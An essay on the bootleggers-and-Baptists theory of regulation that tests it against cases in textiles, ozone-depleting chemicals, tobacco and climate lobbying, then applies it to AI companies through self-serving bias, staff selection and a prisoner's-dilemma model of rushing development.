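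Asking openly for a favour can backfire. McLaughlin, Smith and Sobel (2019), in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the risks of rent seeking*, give the example of Amazon, which cancelled a planned second headquarters in New York after local anger over $3 billion in public subsidies. They quote Shogren's argument that money given to moral campaigners makes a controversial rule politically easier to support.

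Suppose a rule would be worth $10 million to a company, so that each percentage point added to the rule's chance of passing is worth $100,000. Spending another $100,000 on its own lobbying would add one point, so the company would only break even. Giving the same sum to a church campaign for the rule would add three points and leave the company $200,000 ahead. It should keep giving until a further $100,000 adds only one point. It should give nothing if the church would cut its own fundraising by the same amount, or if the public would probably find out and stop trusting the church.

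Shogren concluded that the subsidy provides a "moral smoke screen". Researchers measuring how much companies spend on seeking favours will find it very hard to separate this money from real public-interest work, so their estimates may be too low. This prediction is plausible but hard to test, because if it is right, the evidence will be hard to find.

### The gas industry and the Sierra Club

The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, is an unusually well-documented case. Its Beyond Coal campaign tries to stop new coal-fired power plants and close old ones. Natural gas competes with coal as a fuel for electricity, so gas companies gain when the campaign succeeds. TIME's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry* (2012) reported that the club had accepted over $25 million from the industry between 2007 and 2010 to help fund the campaign, mostly from Aubrey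 McClendon, the chief executive of Chesapeake Energy, one of the biggest gas drillers. The Sierra Club's *Clean Energy*, an account by its executive director, put the total from people and subsidiaries linked to Chesapeake at more than $26 million.

The donors stayed anonymous until 2012. Anyone adding up the gas industry's political spending before then would have missed the money, as Shogren's model implies. In 2009, while the donations were arriving, Carl Pope, who then ran the club, travelled with McClendon to promote gas over coal.

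It is less clear that the money changed anyone's mind. The campaign began in 2002, five years before the first gift, and the Sierra Club said it had already been very successful. The club also said its board had accepted gas as a possible step towards cleaner energy based on the best science of the time. TIME pointed out that other environmentalists held the same view. Michael Brune, who succeeded Pope as executive director in 2010, said the gifts came with no conditions.

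Shogren's argument holds even if the gifts change no one's mind, since a donor can help people do more of what they already want to do. Hall and Deardorff (2006) later described lobbying in a similar way in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*. In their model, lobbyists give selected legislators information and labour, much like a matching grant, rather than buying their votes or persuading them.

The alliance broke down over what should replace coal. Local chapters of the club had become alarmed by hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which drillers pump water and chemicals into rock to release gas. In 2010 the board accepted Brune's recommendation to stop taking the money. He told TIME that this meant refusing another $30 million that had been promised verbally, about a quarter of the club's annual budget. Chesapeake said the decision to end the funding was mutual. If Brune's account is right,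 the club gave up a lot of money for its principles. But it had kept the gifts secret for years, and Brune admitted that the secrecy had prevented an open relationship with its supporters.

### A footnote to Stigler and Peltzman

Yandle called his theory a footnote to the work of Stigler and Peltzman. He added to their work the claim that "rhetoric matters a lot" in politics, and that neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions are enough on their own.

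In the earlier example of Peltzman's model, the regulator stopped raising the price at $16, but moral appeals might lead it to go higher. Suppose campaigners convince buyers that the rule protects children, so that $4 of added profit, instead of $8, gains enough support to offset what a $1 price increase loses. Raising the price from $17 to $18 adds $5 of profit, and going to $19 would add only $3, so the regulator stops at $18. The industry earns $96 instead of $84 without spending more on lobbying.

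This also partly answers Posner, who had compared talk of the public interest to fraud. In Yandle's theory, much of that talk is sincere. Shamoun and Yandle write that the Baptists' arguments work because they are "delivered in earnest", even when misguided. The bootlegger benefits from an honest person's reputation and may not have to say anything himself.

The theory is also compatible with good rules. Shamoun and Yandle state that a successful coalition of bootleggers and Baptists does not mean that the result is bad for society.

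### Does the theory fit any law after the fact?

Yandle wrote that bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere". McKenzie recalled in Boudreaux and Meiners's collection that Yandle's colleagues at Clemson had kept asking what was wrong with the argument when he tried it out on them, because it seemed "too neat and settled".

Almost every rule raises somebody's income and wins somebody's praise, so a researcher who looks for both will usually find them. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, for instance, cites a 2011 study which found that fatal road accidents changed little in states that repealed their Sunday alcohol laws. It argues that Yandle's theory is needed to expose the bootleggers behind laws that otherwise seem ineffective. But the Baptists wanted to keep the Sabbath, and a law can do that without reducing accidents, so the study's finding is not evidence of who else supported the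 laws.

Yandle's clues can have explanations other than bootleggers. A commenter on an Econlib (2014) post about the theory suggested that states may restrict the sale of alcohol, and not its consumption, because of enforcement costs. It is easier to inspect shops than every home. Yandle also argued in 1983 that regulators like simple, uniform rules for their own reasons, and that preference could explain some rules without any bootleggers. It would account for part of the scrubber requirement, because an inspector can easily see whether a plant has a scrubber. Stricter limits on new plants may exist because it is often cheaper to design pollution controls into a plant than to add them later.

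The claim that lasting rules need both groups seems too strong. Smith and Yandle's 2014 book compared moral appeals without hidden financial beneficiaries to "a sailboat without a breeze". Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, replied with the example of laws against price gouging, which forbid sellers to raise prices sharply after a natural disaster. Lee thought it more realistic that local merchants would dislike these laws for holding down their own prices than that they would support them to keep out competitors from elsewhere. Politicians pass them anyway because voters detest price gougers. In Lee's view, the theory leaves out voters, whose anger can produce a law without any organised group. An article published by the Cato Institute also allowed for exceptions, arguing that bootleggers acting alone are more likely to succeed than Baptists acting alone.

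It is better to treat the theory as a tendency and admit exceptions such as price-gouging laws. A defender could argue that these laws have a beneficiary nobody has noticed yet, but that argument would make the theory impossible to refute. Shamoun and Yandle similarly concede that the theory may not explain why a restriction on alcohol arrived when it did, though it can be powerful in explaining the restriction's detailed provisions.

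On that reading, a researcher should look for details that the moral aim does not require and simple administration does not explain, then for evidence that those who gain from these details worked to get them. The scrubber law meets most of this standard. The owl case lacks evidence that those who gained worked to get the details.

McLaughlin and colleagues reasoned that if moral cover protects companies from public anger, political spending should affect social regulation, where such cover is easy to find, more than economic regulation. To test this, they matched each industry's campaign contributions and lobbying from 1998 to 2012 with a yearly measure of the federal rules that applied to it. They sorted the rules into social and economic ones using another research centre's existing labels for the agencies, so they could not choose the categories to suit their theory. The results supported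 the prediction.

The finding supports the theory, but the comparison uses the type of rule as a proxy for moral cover and does not identify any actual Baptists. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because an industry that expects more safety rules may hire more lobbyists to fight them.

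## 1982–2020: tests in textiles, chemicals, tobacco and energy

McLaughlin and colleagues compared whole categories of regulation, so their work doesn't show whether any particular company wanted the rule it got. Studies of single industries come closer to showing this. Economists have used share prices to estimate who gained from a rule and lobbying records to see who supported it. In the tobacco industry, lawsuits made a company's internal documents public.

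### Textiles: share prices and cotton dust

Workers who breathe cotton dust for years can develop byssinosis, a lung disease. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tightened its limit on the dust in textile mills. Mills had to install advanced ventilation and modernise much of their equipment, according to *OSHA's Cotton Dust Standard*, an account by the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy group. They had four years to do so and had to supply respirators in the meantime. The industry's trade association sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the standard in June 1981.

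Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, argued that such a standard can raise the profits of some firms that have to obey it. The mills that comply most cheaply would gain because the rule raises their rivals' costs. They tested the idea with an event study, which measures how much better or worse a company's shares do than the movement of the whole market would predict. The difference is called the abnormal return:

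abnormal return = *R* − [*R*<sub>f</sub> + β × (*R*<sub>m</sub> − *R*<sub>f</sub>)]

Here *R* is the return on the share, *R*<sub>m</sub> is the return on the market, *R*<sub>f</sub> is the return on a safe investment, and β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. If a safe investment pays 0.5 percent in a month, the market returns 2.5 percent and β is 1.2, the share's predicted return is 2.9 percent. A mill whose shares return 5 percent that month has an abnormal return of 2.1 percentage points.

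Maloney and McCormick used monthly returns on 14 textile firms over twelve months and focused on 1980, the year the cotton dust standard took effect, according to Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995) in *The Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*. They found positive abnormal returns for cotton firms and for makers of man-made fibres. Investors seemed to expect the expensive health rule to make the regulated firms richer.

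Fourteen firms are a small sample, and firms in one industry tend to rise and fall together. Over a whole year, any other good news for textiles would also produce positive abnormal returns. To reduce this problem, *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards* (Hughes, Magat and Ricks, 1986) used daily returns around 17 events in the standard's history. No single event moved share prices by a statistically significant amount. Together, the price changes suggested that investors expected the standard to hurt the industry or leave it unaffected. The best estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23 percent of their market value, and larger cotton firms had no advantage over smaller ones.

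The 23 percent estimate is imprecise, because the range that Hughes and his colleagues thought plausible started at an insignificant loss. Event studies also understate the effect of news that investors expect. If a court ruling will cost a mill $10 million and investors already think it 60 percent likely, the ruling lowers the mill's value by only $4 million. Studying many events captures more of the gradual change in expectations, but it adds days on which unrelated news can move the price.

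Feroz and colleagues used company accounts from 1974 to 1991 instead of share prices. They compared each year's revenue with the assets, equity and costs that firms used to earn it, adjusting for import competition. They found that surviving firms became more efficient after 1981 and concluded that smaller firms bore a disproportionate share of the cost. This fits Maloney and McCormick's theory better than the 1986 study does. But the number of firms fell throughout the period, and weak firms usually close first, so average efficiency would probably have risen anyway. The Cry Wolf Project similarly thinks that the older plants that closed would probably have done so without the standard, because of foreign competition. A mill can also become more efficient and still be poorer than if it had never had to buy the equipment.

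Textiles provide weak support for the idea that costly rules enrich the firms that obey them. The better-designed of the two share-price studies found a loss or no effect. Share prices also cannot show that any mill wanted the standard, and the trade association had gone to the Supreme Court to stop it.

### Chemicals: DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, questioned the evidence for years but said it would stop making the gases if science showed them to be harmful. The company worked on substitutes in the late 1970s but cut back in the early 1980s, when new limits looked unlikely.

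British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs. A year later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that originally required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

The commercial explanation for DuPont's change of position is that limiting CFCs would create a market for substitutes, and DuPont had more research to draw on than most of its competitors. The substitutes cost several times as much as CFCs, so refrigerator makers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were legal. DuPont also had reason to prefer a treaty to an American law, because a treaty would bind its foreign competitors too. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, while many European producers kept selling CFCs to aerosol makers. A second American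 ban would have put DuPont at a further disadvantage.

All of this was about as true in 1980, when DuPont was losing interest in substitutes, as it was in 1986. In between, the scientific evidence grew stronger and, largely as a result, regulation became more likely. So we cannot tell from the timing whether the company responded to the danger or to the prospect of a new market.

DuPont's conduct in March 1988 is more informative. Early that month its chief executive told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. About three weeks later, after an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer had also thinned over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop making them. A company that mainly wanted to sell substitutes would presumably have welcomed deeper cuts from the start. But DuPont did not yet have substitutes ready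 to sell in quantity, so even a purely commercial firm might have wanted to wait. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, so it could give them up much more easily than a firm that depended on them.

Commercial interest probably explains why DuPont preferred a treaty that covered its competitors and why it could afford to support one, but it explains the sudden change in 1988 less well. Whatever the motives, most observers regard the treaty as a success. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it, governments have since tightened it to eliminate CFCs, and scientists who assess the ozone layer for the UN expect it to recover over Antarctica around 2066.

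### Tobacco: what Philip Morris wanted

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate cigarettes, on the grounds that nicotine is a drug and cigarettes are devices that deliver it. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, sued along with four other American manufacturers, and they won in the Supreme Court in March 2000. Shortly afterwards Philip Morris began to say publicly that it supported regulation.

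A 1998 settlement with 46 states forced the tobacco companies to release internal documents, so outsiders could compare what Philip Morris said in public with what it said in private. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, searched an online archive of these documents. They found more than 18,000, of which about 3,000 were relevant, most of them from 2000 and 2001.

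The company told its board in March 2001 that regulation was part of a plan to be seen as a normal, legitimate business. In its own national poll that month, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of the company fell from 50 percent to 35 percent after respondents learned that it supported FDA regulation. Managers also thought that some regulation was inevitable, and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder law than a later Democratic one.

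Philip Morris used 12 focus groups to test public explanations for its support of regulation. Participants found business reasons, such as predictability or avoiding lawsuits, more plausible than moral ones. The company then made stability and predictability its core messages, along with making sure that only informed adults smoked. Unlike Yandle's bootleggers, who hide behind a moral cause, Philip Morris found that admitting to a commercial motive made it more believable. A company's admission of self-interest is therefore poor evidence that it has disclosed all its reasons.

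An internal memo quoted in SourceWatch's *Campaign to Achieve FDA Regulation of Tobacco* gives another motive. Its author expected other tobacco companies to oppose FDA regulation, which would give Philip Morris "a chance to distinguish itself from its competitors as a good corporate citizen". This advantage would come from a better reputation rather than from raising rivals' costs. According to UCSF's press release *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005), the company also planned to divide public health groups.

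Philip Morris wanted regulation that kept a clause in a 1965 law, which preempted some state rules on cigarettes and which courts had read as blocking certain lawsuits for damages. When Senator Bill Frist's staff drafted an FDA bill that would repeal the clause, the company's chief lobbyist told them the company would do "everything in our power to kill this bill". Philip Morris also suggested wording to members of Congress. It favoured two bills, Frist's and a narrower one in the House, but tried to hide its support to avoid seeming to dictate terms.

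Its polling was also designed to make its preferred rule look moderate. Pollsters first asked voters to choose between extremes, such as no further regulation of the industry or regulation that would nearly eliminate it. They then offered a compromise that matched the company's position, and 70 percent accepted it.

Major health groups and Philip Morris worked for the same tobacco legislation for years before Congress passed a law in 2009. Givel (2005) reports that both supported identical Senate and House bills in 2004. The health groups argued that the bills would protect children and save lives, so in Yandle's terms they were the Baptists.

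The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act included only some of what Philip Morris had asked for in 2001. The table compares the company's 2001 position with the Act's provisions, as described in *Compromise or Capitulation* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) and a survey article, *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products*.

| Subject | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | What the 2009 law contained |
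|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | No power to eliminate it | The FDA may reduce it, but not to zero |
| Warnings | Text only, on 25 percent of the pack | Large picture warnings on the front and back |
| "Light" and similar terms | Permission to keep using them | A ban on "light", "mild" and "low tar" |
| Marketing | No restrictions on marketing seen mainly by adults | FDA power to restrict advertising and promotion |
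| Preemption | Keep the 1965 clause | Wider state powers over marketing, but preemption of state product standards |

Glantz and colleagues opposed the law as a bad compromise, and some of their objections concern details that Philip Morris's public position did not mention. Cigarettes already on sale on 15 February 2007 did not need the FDA's approval, while later products generally did. Such a grandfather clause is one of Yandle's clues, and it most benefits the company with the best-selling existing brands. The law also reserved three of the 12 seats on a scientific advisory committee for non-voting representatives of the tobacco industry. Glantz and colleagues argued that even a perfect law would help Philip Morris, the market leader, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market.

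They also feared that smokers would take "FDA regulated" to mean safer. Philip Morris's own research gave this fear some support, finding that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe. The law forbade companies to suggest that the FDA endorsed their products, but Glantz and colleagues doubted that the courts would uphold the ban.

Some of the losses in the table were smaller in practice. Cigarette companies challenged the picture warnings as a violation of free speech, and an appeals court struck them down in 2012, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*, another survey article. The FDA issued new ones in 2020, but lawsuits were still delaying them at the end of 2022. The ban on the word "light" may also have changed little, because in other countries that banned such terms, smokers could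 still recognise the old strengths by the colour of the pack.

The documents are the best evidence of motive in any of these cases, because the people who wrote them did not expect the public to read them. But McDaniel and Malone found few from after 2001 and none from 2004, so the record ends well before the final negotiations. The documents also show what Philip Morris wanted more clearly than what it achieved. For example, a ban on removing all nicotine could reflect the company's lobbying or legislators' fear of a black market.

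### Energy: who lobbies for climate rules

Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, argues that some companies lobby for climate laws that raise their own costs because the laws may raise their competitors' costs more. Alcoa, an aluminium producer, had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power and supported a national climate bill in 2009. Its competitor Noranda, which depended on a utility that burned mostly coal, lobbied against the bill.

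In Kennard's model, two firms sell the same product and decide how much to make. Regulation adds *c*<sub>1</sub> to the cost of each unit the first firm makes and *c*<sub>2</sub> to the cost of each unit the second makes. With α for the size of the market, the first firm's profit is

π<sub>1</sub> = (α + *c*<sub>2</sub> − 2*c*<sub>1</sub>)² / 9

The first firm gains from regulation only if the rule adds more than twice as much to the second firm's unit cost (*c*<sub>2</sub>) as to its own (*c*<sub>1</sub>). If α is 30, each firm earns 100 without regulation. A rule that adds 1.50 to the first firm's unit cost and 6 to the second's raises the first firm's profit to 121 and cuts the second's to about 42. If the rule adds 4 and 6 instead, the first firm's profit falls to about 87, even though its unit cost rises by less than the second firm's.

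In the model, helping the dirtier firm comply, for instance with free pollution permits, can lead to weaker regulation, because the cleaner firm then has less to gain and lobbies less. The model also suggests that firms that would benefit from a rule will barely lobby for it when politicians have no interest in passing it. Kennard thinks this could explain why nearly all the corporate lobbying on climate under President George W. Bush came from opponents. If so, a company may start to support regulation once it becomes likely, as DuPont and Philip Morris did, without changing its mind about whether it would gain.

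Kennard tested the theory on the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, which would have capped national greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. She began with 8,216 publicly traded American firms, but missing data reduced her two main analyses to 2,722 and 531 observations. She counted a firm as a supporter if it had disclosed lobbying on the bill and publicly backed it.

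She did not have figures for each firm's expected costs, so she used location. She measured the share of a firm's competitors in areas that relied heavily on coal for electricity and, separately, the share in areas with coal reserves. A firm one standard deviation above the average on either measure was about 70 percent more likely to lobby for the bill. Only about 0.8 percent of firms lobbied in favour, so a 70 percent increase would bring the figure to roughly 1.4 percent.

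Kennard calls the estimates "purely correlational". The firm's own location in a high-cost area had a small and statistically insignificant effect, which she takes as a sign that relative costs matter more than absolute ones. Measurement error may be a simpler explanation. If a company's recorded address is often not where it makes things, the errors will partly cancel out in an average over many competitors but not in a single firm's own figure. The definition of support also misses companies that helped quietly, such as by paying an environmental group to campaign, as Shogren's model would predict.

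Share prices gave some further support. After the House of Representatives passed the bill, manufacturers' shares had negative abnormal returns on average, but in many industries a minority of firms had positive ones. Maloney and McCormick's theory predicts this pattern within an industry, and it is easier to see in Kennard's large sample than in a study of 14 mills.

Firms do not always know in advance whether a regulation will benefit them. Xcel Energy, the largest electricity provider in Colorado, opposed a state requirement to use renewable energy that voters approved in 2004. It then found that the rule was harder on its competitors' older natural gas plants, gained market share, and joined a successful campaign for a stricter requirement in 2007. Its later gains were therefore not evidence that it had wanted the original rule.

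Companies also helped write the 2009 bill. Kennard reports that it followed draft legislation from the US Climate Action Partnership, an industry group that included Alcoa, BP and Duke Energy. The bill stalled in the Senate, so nobody can measure how it would have affected its supporters.

### Dudley's account from inside government

From 2007 to 2009, Susan Dudley ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Her 2018 paper *Bootleggers & Baptists*, also a chapter in Boudreaux and Meiners's collection, applies Yandle's theory to her time in government under several administrations and to the first 18 months of the Trump administration. She found the pattern in all of them, but the moral arguments that succeeded varied dramatically from one administration to another, so companies may need new moral allies after an election. In 2001, Philip Morris similarly advised its lobbyists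 to tell Republicans that regulation would appeal to suburban women who were swing voters, and to tell Democrats that limited FDA powers were the sensible course.

Dudley also observed that companies generally say they want less regulation but often resist the removal of particular rules. One reason, according to Kennard's theory, is that a firm that can comply more cheaply than its rivals loses that advantage if the rule is removed. A firm that has already bought the required equipment might object for the same reason. A rule could therefore last even if no company wanted it at first, which differs from how a lasting coalition forms in Yandle's story.

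Dudley thinks institutions can strengthen or counteract these pressures. Her account is useful because she saw rules before they were final, but she is only one official and shares Yandle's outlook. Her claim that the pattern is universal is as hard to refute as Yandle's.

### Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof

Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argued in their edited book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars were too quick to call a rule captured just because an industry had benefited from it. They said anyone alleging capture should define the public interest in a way that others can challenge, show that the policy departs from it in the industry's favour, and show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

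It is hard to say whether the cotton dust standard departed from the public interest. Viscusi (1985), in *Cotton dust regulation*, found that it improved workers' health at a much lower cost than expected, but that the cost still far exceeded the value of the results and much more efficient methods were available. The standard therefore departs from the public interest if that means benefits should exceed costs. But the Environmental Law Reporter (1981) noted that the Supreme Court's ruling raised serious doubts about whether OSHA could base its standards on such a comparison at all, so the standard may not depart from the public interest if that means what Congress told OSHA to pursue. The charge of capture fails under either definition because the industry fought the rule.

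| Case | Does the policy depart from the public interest? | Did the industry intend this? | Did it have an effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton dust | Yes if benefits must exceed costs, otherwise probably not | No, its trade association sued to stop the standard | None shown |
| Ozone | No, the treaty is widely judged a success | DuPont probably sought a commercial advantage, but not a weak treaty | Its support probably helped the treaty |
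| Tobacco | In part, through the exemption for existing products and other limits on the FDA | Yes, internal documents show that Philip Morris wanted a limited law | Plausible, though the company lost on several points |
| Climate bill of 2009 | Not shown | Some firms probably sought an advantage over competitors | The House bill followed an industry draft, but never became law |

Only tobacco comes close to meeting the standard, and whether it does depends on what the 2009 act is compared with. The health groups that supported the act believed they could not win FDA regulation without compromising with the industry. If they were right, the alternative was no law, and the act moved policy towards the public interest despite its concessions. Glantz and colleagues instead compared it with the law they thought Congress could have passed after the 2008 election brought in a president more sympathetic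 to public health. They pointed out that the act's basic terms dated from several years earlier, when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power. On that comparison, Philip Morris gained by settling the terms early, as its managers had hoped to do in 2001.

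## 1995–2025: how one person or firm can hold both motives

Philip Morris and the health groups backed the same tobacco bill, but they were easy to tell apart. Yandle's theory relies on Baptists and bootleggers being separate groups. An executive who warns that his own product is dangerous, and whose company would profit from the rule he proposes, fills both roles.

Yandle came close to describing a person or firm with both motives in the 2014 book he wrote with his grandson, the economist Adam Smith. Most of the book treats the two groups as separate, but they conclude, in a line the Cato Institute quotes, that "we are all at least a little bit Bootlegger, a little bit Baptist". They also argue that once a coalition succeeds, seeking political favours becomes more attractive to it than producing something. A campaigner whose income comes to depend on a rule could therefore turn into a bootlegger.

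The alliance works differently when one actor has both motives. A church is useful to a bootlegger because it doesn't profit from the rule, whereas a company that makes the moral case itself has to persuade people to overlook its interest. Separate groups can also split publicly, as the Sierra Club and the gas industry did, but a single company has the same disagreement internally, where outsiders can't see it. Researchers also can't test whether the Baptists would have supported the rule without the bootleggers, because there is no separate group of Baptists to study.

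One person or firm can come to hold both motives in at least four ways: self-serving bias, selection of who enters the industry, a division of labour inside the firm, and a real overlap between profit and safety. All four may apply to the same company at once.

### Self-serving bias

People tend to read evidence in the way that suits them, often without noticing. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, tested whether this could explain why people go to court when settling would be cheaper. In one group of asbestos lawsuits, only 37 cents of every dollar the two sides spent reached the plaintiffs.

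The researchers gave students a 27-page file from a real lawsuit. A car had hit a motorcyclist, who was suing the driver for $100,000. The file was ambiguous, since no witness had seen the collision and the driver admitted only to drinking earlier that day. Each student played the plaintiff or the defendant, guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same file, and said what settlement would be fair. Each pair then had half an hour to reach a deal, and paid legal costs if they took too long.

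The researchers had already used this case in 1993. The plaintiffs and defendants in that study knew that they had read the same pages. In a survey of experiments in law and economics, McAdams (1998) reports that the plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher on average than the defendants did, and that the settlement they thought fair was $17,709 higher. The gap in predictions was nearly half the judge's award of $30,560.

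In the 1995 experiment, 72 percent of pairs settled when the students learned their roles before reading the file, and 94 percent settled when they learned them afterward. The two sides' predictions and ideas of fairness differed only when they knew their roles while reading. McAdams concludes that people interpret information in their own favor if they have a stake in it when they receive it. Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019), and Spamann (2024) lists theirs as a successful replication.

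The experiment gives more reason to suspect bias in Amodei's proposals for regulation than in his belief that AI is dangerous. Amodei says he was already working on the risks of AI before Anthropic existed. If so, his belief is a little like the opinion of a student who read the file before learning his role, although he already earned his living in the field. His detailed proposals for what Congress should demand of AI companies date from 2026, when he was running one.

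Other studies suggest that ideas of fairness are especially hard to correct. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, asked half of a group of business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before they bargained. This cut the gap between the two sides' predictions from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35 percent to 4 percent. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, tried a similar prompt on 468 law students who acted as the parties' lawyers, and it reduced the bias in their predictions but not in their views of a fair settlement. An executive who takes objections seriously might likewise reach a balanced estimate of the danger and still have a lopsided idea of a fair rule, although the experiment was about a traffic accident, so the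 analogy is a distant one.

Other remedies have done little. Babcock and colleagues report that when researchers warned students about the bias, the students expected to see it in their opponents but thought they were immune themselves. Stark and Milyavsky mention a study in which offering 100 euros for an accurate prediction made no difference. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glockner (2014) describe a study in which participants investigated a cheating case for either the university or the student. They remained biased even though the researchers had told them to be fair and objective.

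Professionals are also susceptible to this bias. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, found it in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, concluded from the research that it generally persists despite experience and attempts to correct it. She also describes a model she built with two colleagues in which the bias makes a company spend less on preventing accidents, so a company's honest mistake about its own merits can still hurt people.

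These experiments do not show whether self-serving bias would lead an AI executive to overstate or understate the danger of AI. The motorcyclist simply gained from a larger award, whereas a laboratory head's belief that AI is dangerous can both help and hurt him. It may make his product look powerful and justify rules that burden his rivals, but it also invites bans and lawsuits. An investor in start-ups has a simpler interest, since he would rather think the danger is small. Self-serving bias therefore explains opposition to AI rules at least as well as it explains support for them.

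### Who founds and joins the companies

A company can also end up with both conviction and a profit motive without anyone changing his mind. Suppose 1,000 engineers are capable of building advanced AI, and 300 of them think it is seriously dangerous. Of these, 200 stay away. The other 100 think that someone will build it anyway and that it had better be careful people like themselves, so they start a company. Everyone there believes that AI is dangerous and makes money from building it. They sincerely held that belief before they started the company, so an outsider who guessed that the money had produced it, or that it was a sales pitch, would be wrong.

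Research on lawyers has the same difficulty. Lawyers' predictions about their cases lean towards their own side, but Spamann notes that this evidence is hard to interpret because lawyers partly choose which side to work for. Researchers avoid this by assigning sides at random, so that selection cannot explain the bias. Stark and Milyavsky cite a moot court competition in which first-year students argued whichever side they drew and, on average, came to think the merits favoured that side.

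Since people can't be randomly assigned to run AI companies, a partial way to tell selection from bias is to compare what they said about the danger before and after they joined. Their views should stay much the same if selection explains them, and drift towards whatever suits the company if bias does. Amodei's account of his career fits selection, but it is self-reported.

Selection explains why people at these companies fear AI, but their salaries depend on the belief that they should build it. The 200 engineers who stayed away share the fear but reject that belief. They have no company to speak for them, so legislators mostly hear from the 100 who joined. Investors make this worse, because founders who conclude that nobody should build advanced AI have nothing to sell them. Competition also makes it worse, because a company that is too cautious falls behind and stops being a frontier developer.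 The executives who remain are likely to hold beliefs compatible with staying in business.

This does not make the beliefs false. Surgeons also think that surgery is dangerous and that they should be the ones to perform it, and few patients hold that against them. But a patient can ask how a surgeon's earlier operations went, and there is no similar record for the catastrophes that worry AI companies.

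### Division of labour inside a firm

A company can also hold both motives because different employees hold them. Suppose a laboratory's safety researchers propose ten rules that they believe would prevent harm. The lobbyists, who know what the company can afford and what legislators will accept, drop the four that would cost the company most. The investors never discuss the rules, but they judge the chief executive on growth, and he approves the lobbyists' list. The company then campaigns for six real safety measures that it can accept. A reporter who interviewed the researchers would find sincere belief, but would have to compare the two lists to see the self-interest.

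This resembles Shogren's model, in which bootleggers subsidise Baptists, except that the subsidy is a salary and nobody has to hide it. The researchers have some power over their employer. If they are hard to replace, the company may have a commercial reason to support a rule they favour on moral grounds, even one that costs it money, in order to keep them. This is particularly so if, as VandeHei and Allen report, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic already want to stop training new models.

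Internal documents are the best way to find out who decided what, as the Philip Morris case showed. For an AI company, the most useful would be records of which proposals the lobbyists dropped and why. Outsiders rarely see such records unless a court forces a company to release them.

Without them, one can only compare a company's public proposals with the bills it backs, as Bullock did when he contrasted Amodei's November essay with the one federal bill that Anthropic had supported. The mismatch could mean that idealists write the company's essays while lobbyists choose its bills, or that the company accepted a weak bill because it thought Congress would pass nothing stronger, much as the health groups did with tobacco.

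At the top of an AI company, the bootlegger and Baptist roles are no longer divided, because one person has to raise money, recruit researchers and advise legislators. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* describes an auditor who first argues that a client should keep her firm because she can help it succeed, and later has to report on whether the client is likely to survive. When she writes the report, her earlier arguments come to mind more easily. Likewise, a chief executive who has spent a month telling investors that his company is the responsible one may find those arguments the easiest to remember when a senator asks what the law should require.

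### When profit and safety call for the same rule

Sometimes an actor has both motives because the same rule serves both profit and safety. Suppose two companies, A and B, are developing similar AI models. The market is worth $20 billion, and they split it equally if they work at the same speed. If one rushes while the other takes care, the one that rushes gets $16 billion and the other gets $4 billion. Rushing costs a company $4 billion in wasted computing power and repairs. The table gives each company's profit in billions of dollars, with A's first.

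| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| A rushes | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B takes care, A earns 12 by rushing and 10 by taking care. If B rushes, A earns 6 by rushing and 4 by taking care. A therefore rushes whatever B does, and so does B, so each earns 6 instead of the 10 each would earn if both took care. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to take care would not help, because each company would gain by breaking it.

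A law that fines a company $3 billion for rushing solves the problem. Rushing now earns $9 billion instead of $12 billion if the other company takes care, and $3 billion instead of $6 billion if the other company rushes too. Taking care earns more in both cases, so both companies do it, and each earns $10 billion without paying a fine. A company that cares only about profit will ask for this law, even though it would be fined if it rushed.

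Now suppose that if either company rushes, the public faces $15 billion of expected harm, and that A counts this harm as its own loss. If B takes care, A prefers to take care as well, because rushing would earn it $12 billion and cause $15 billion of expected harm. If B rushes, the public faces that harm anyway, so A rushes too because it would rather have $6 billion than $4 billion. So if B cares only about profit, A rushes and asks for a law whether it is sincere or seeks only profit. Two sincere companies could manage without the law if each trusted the other to take care.

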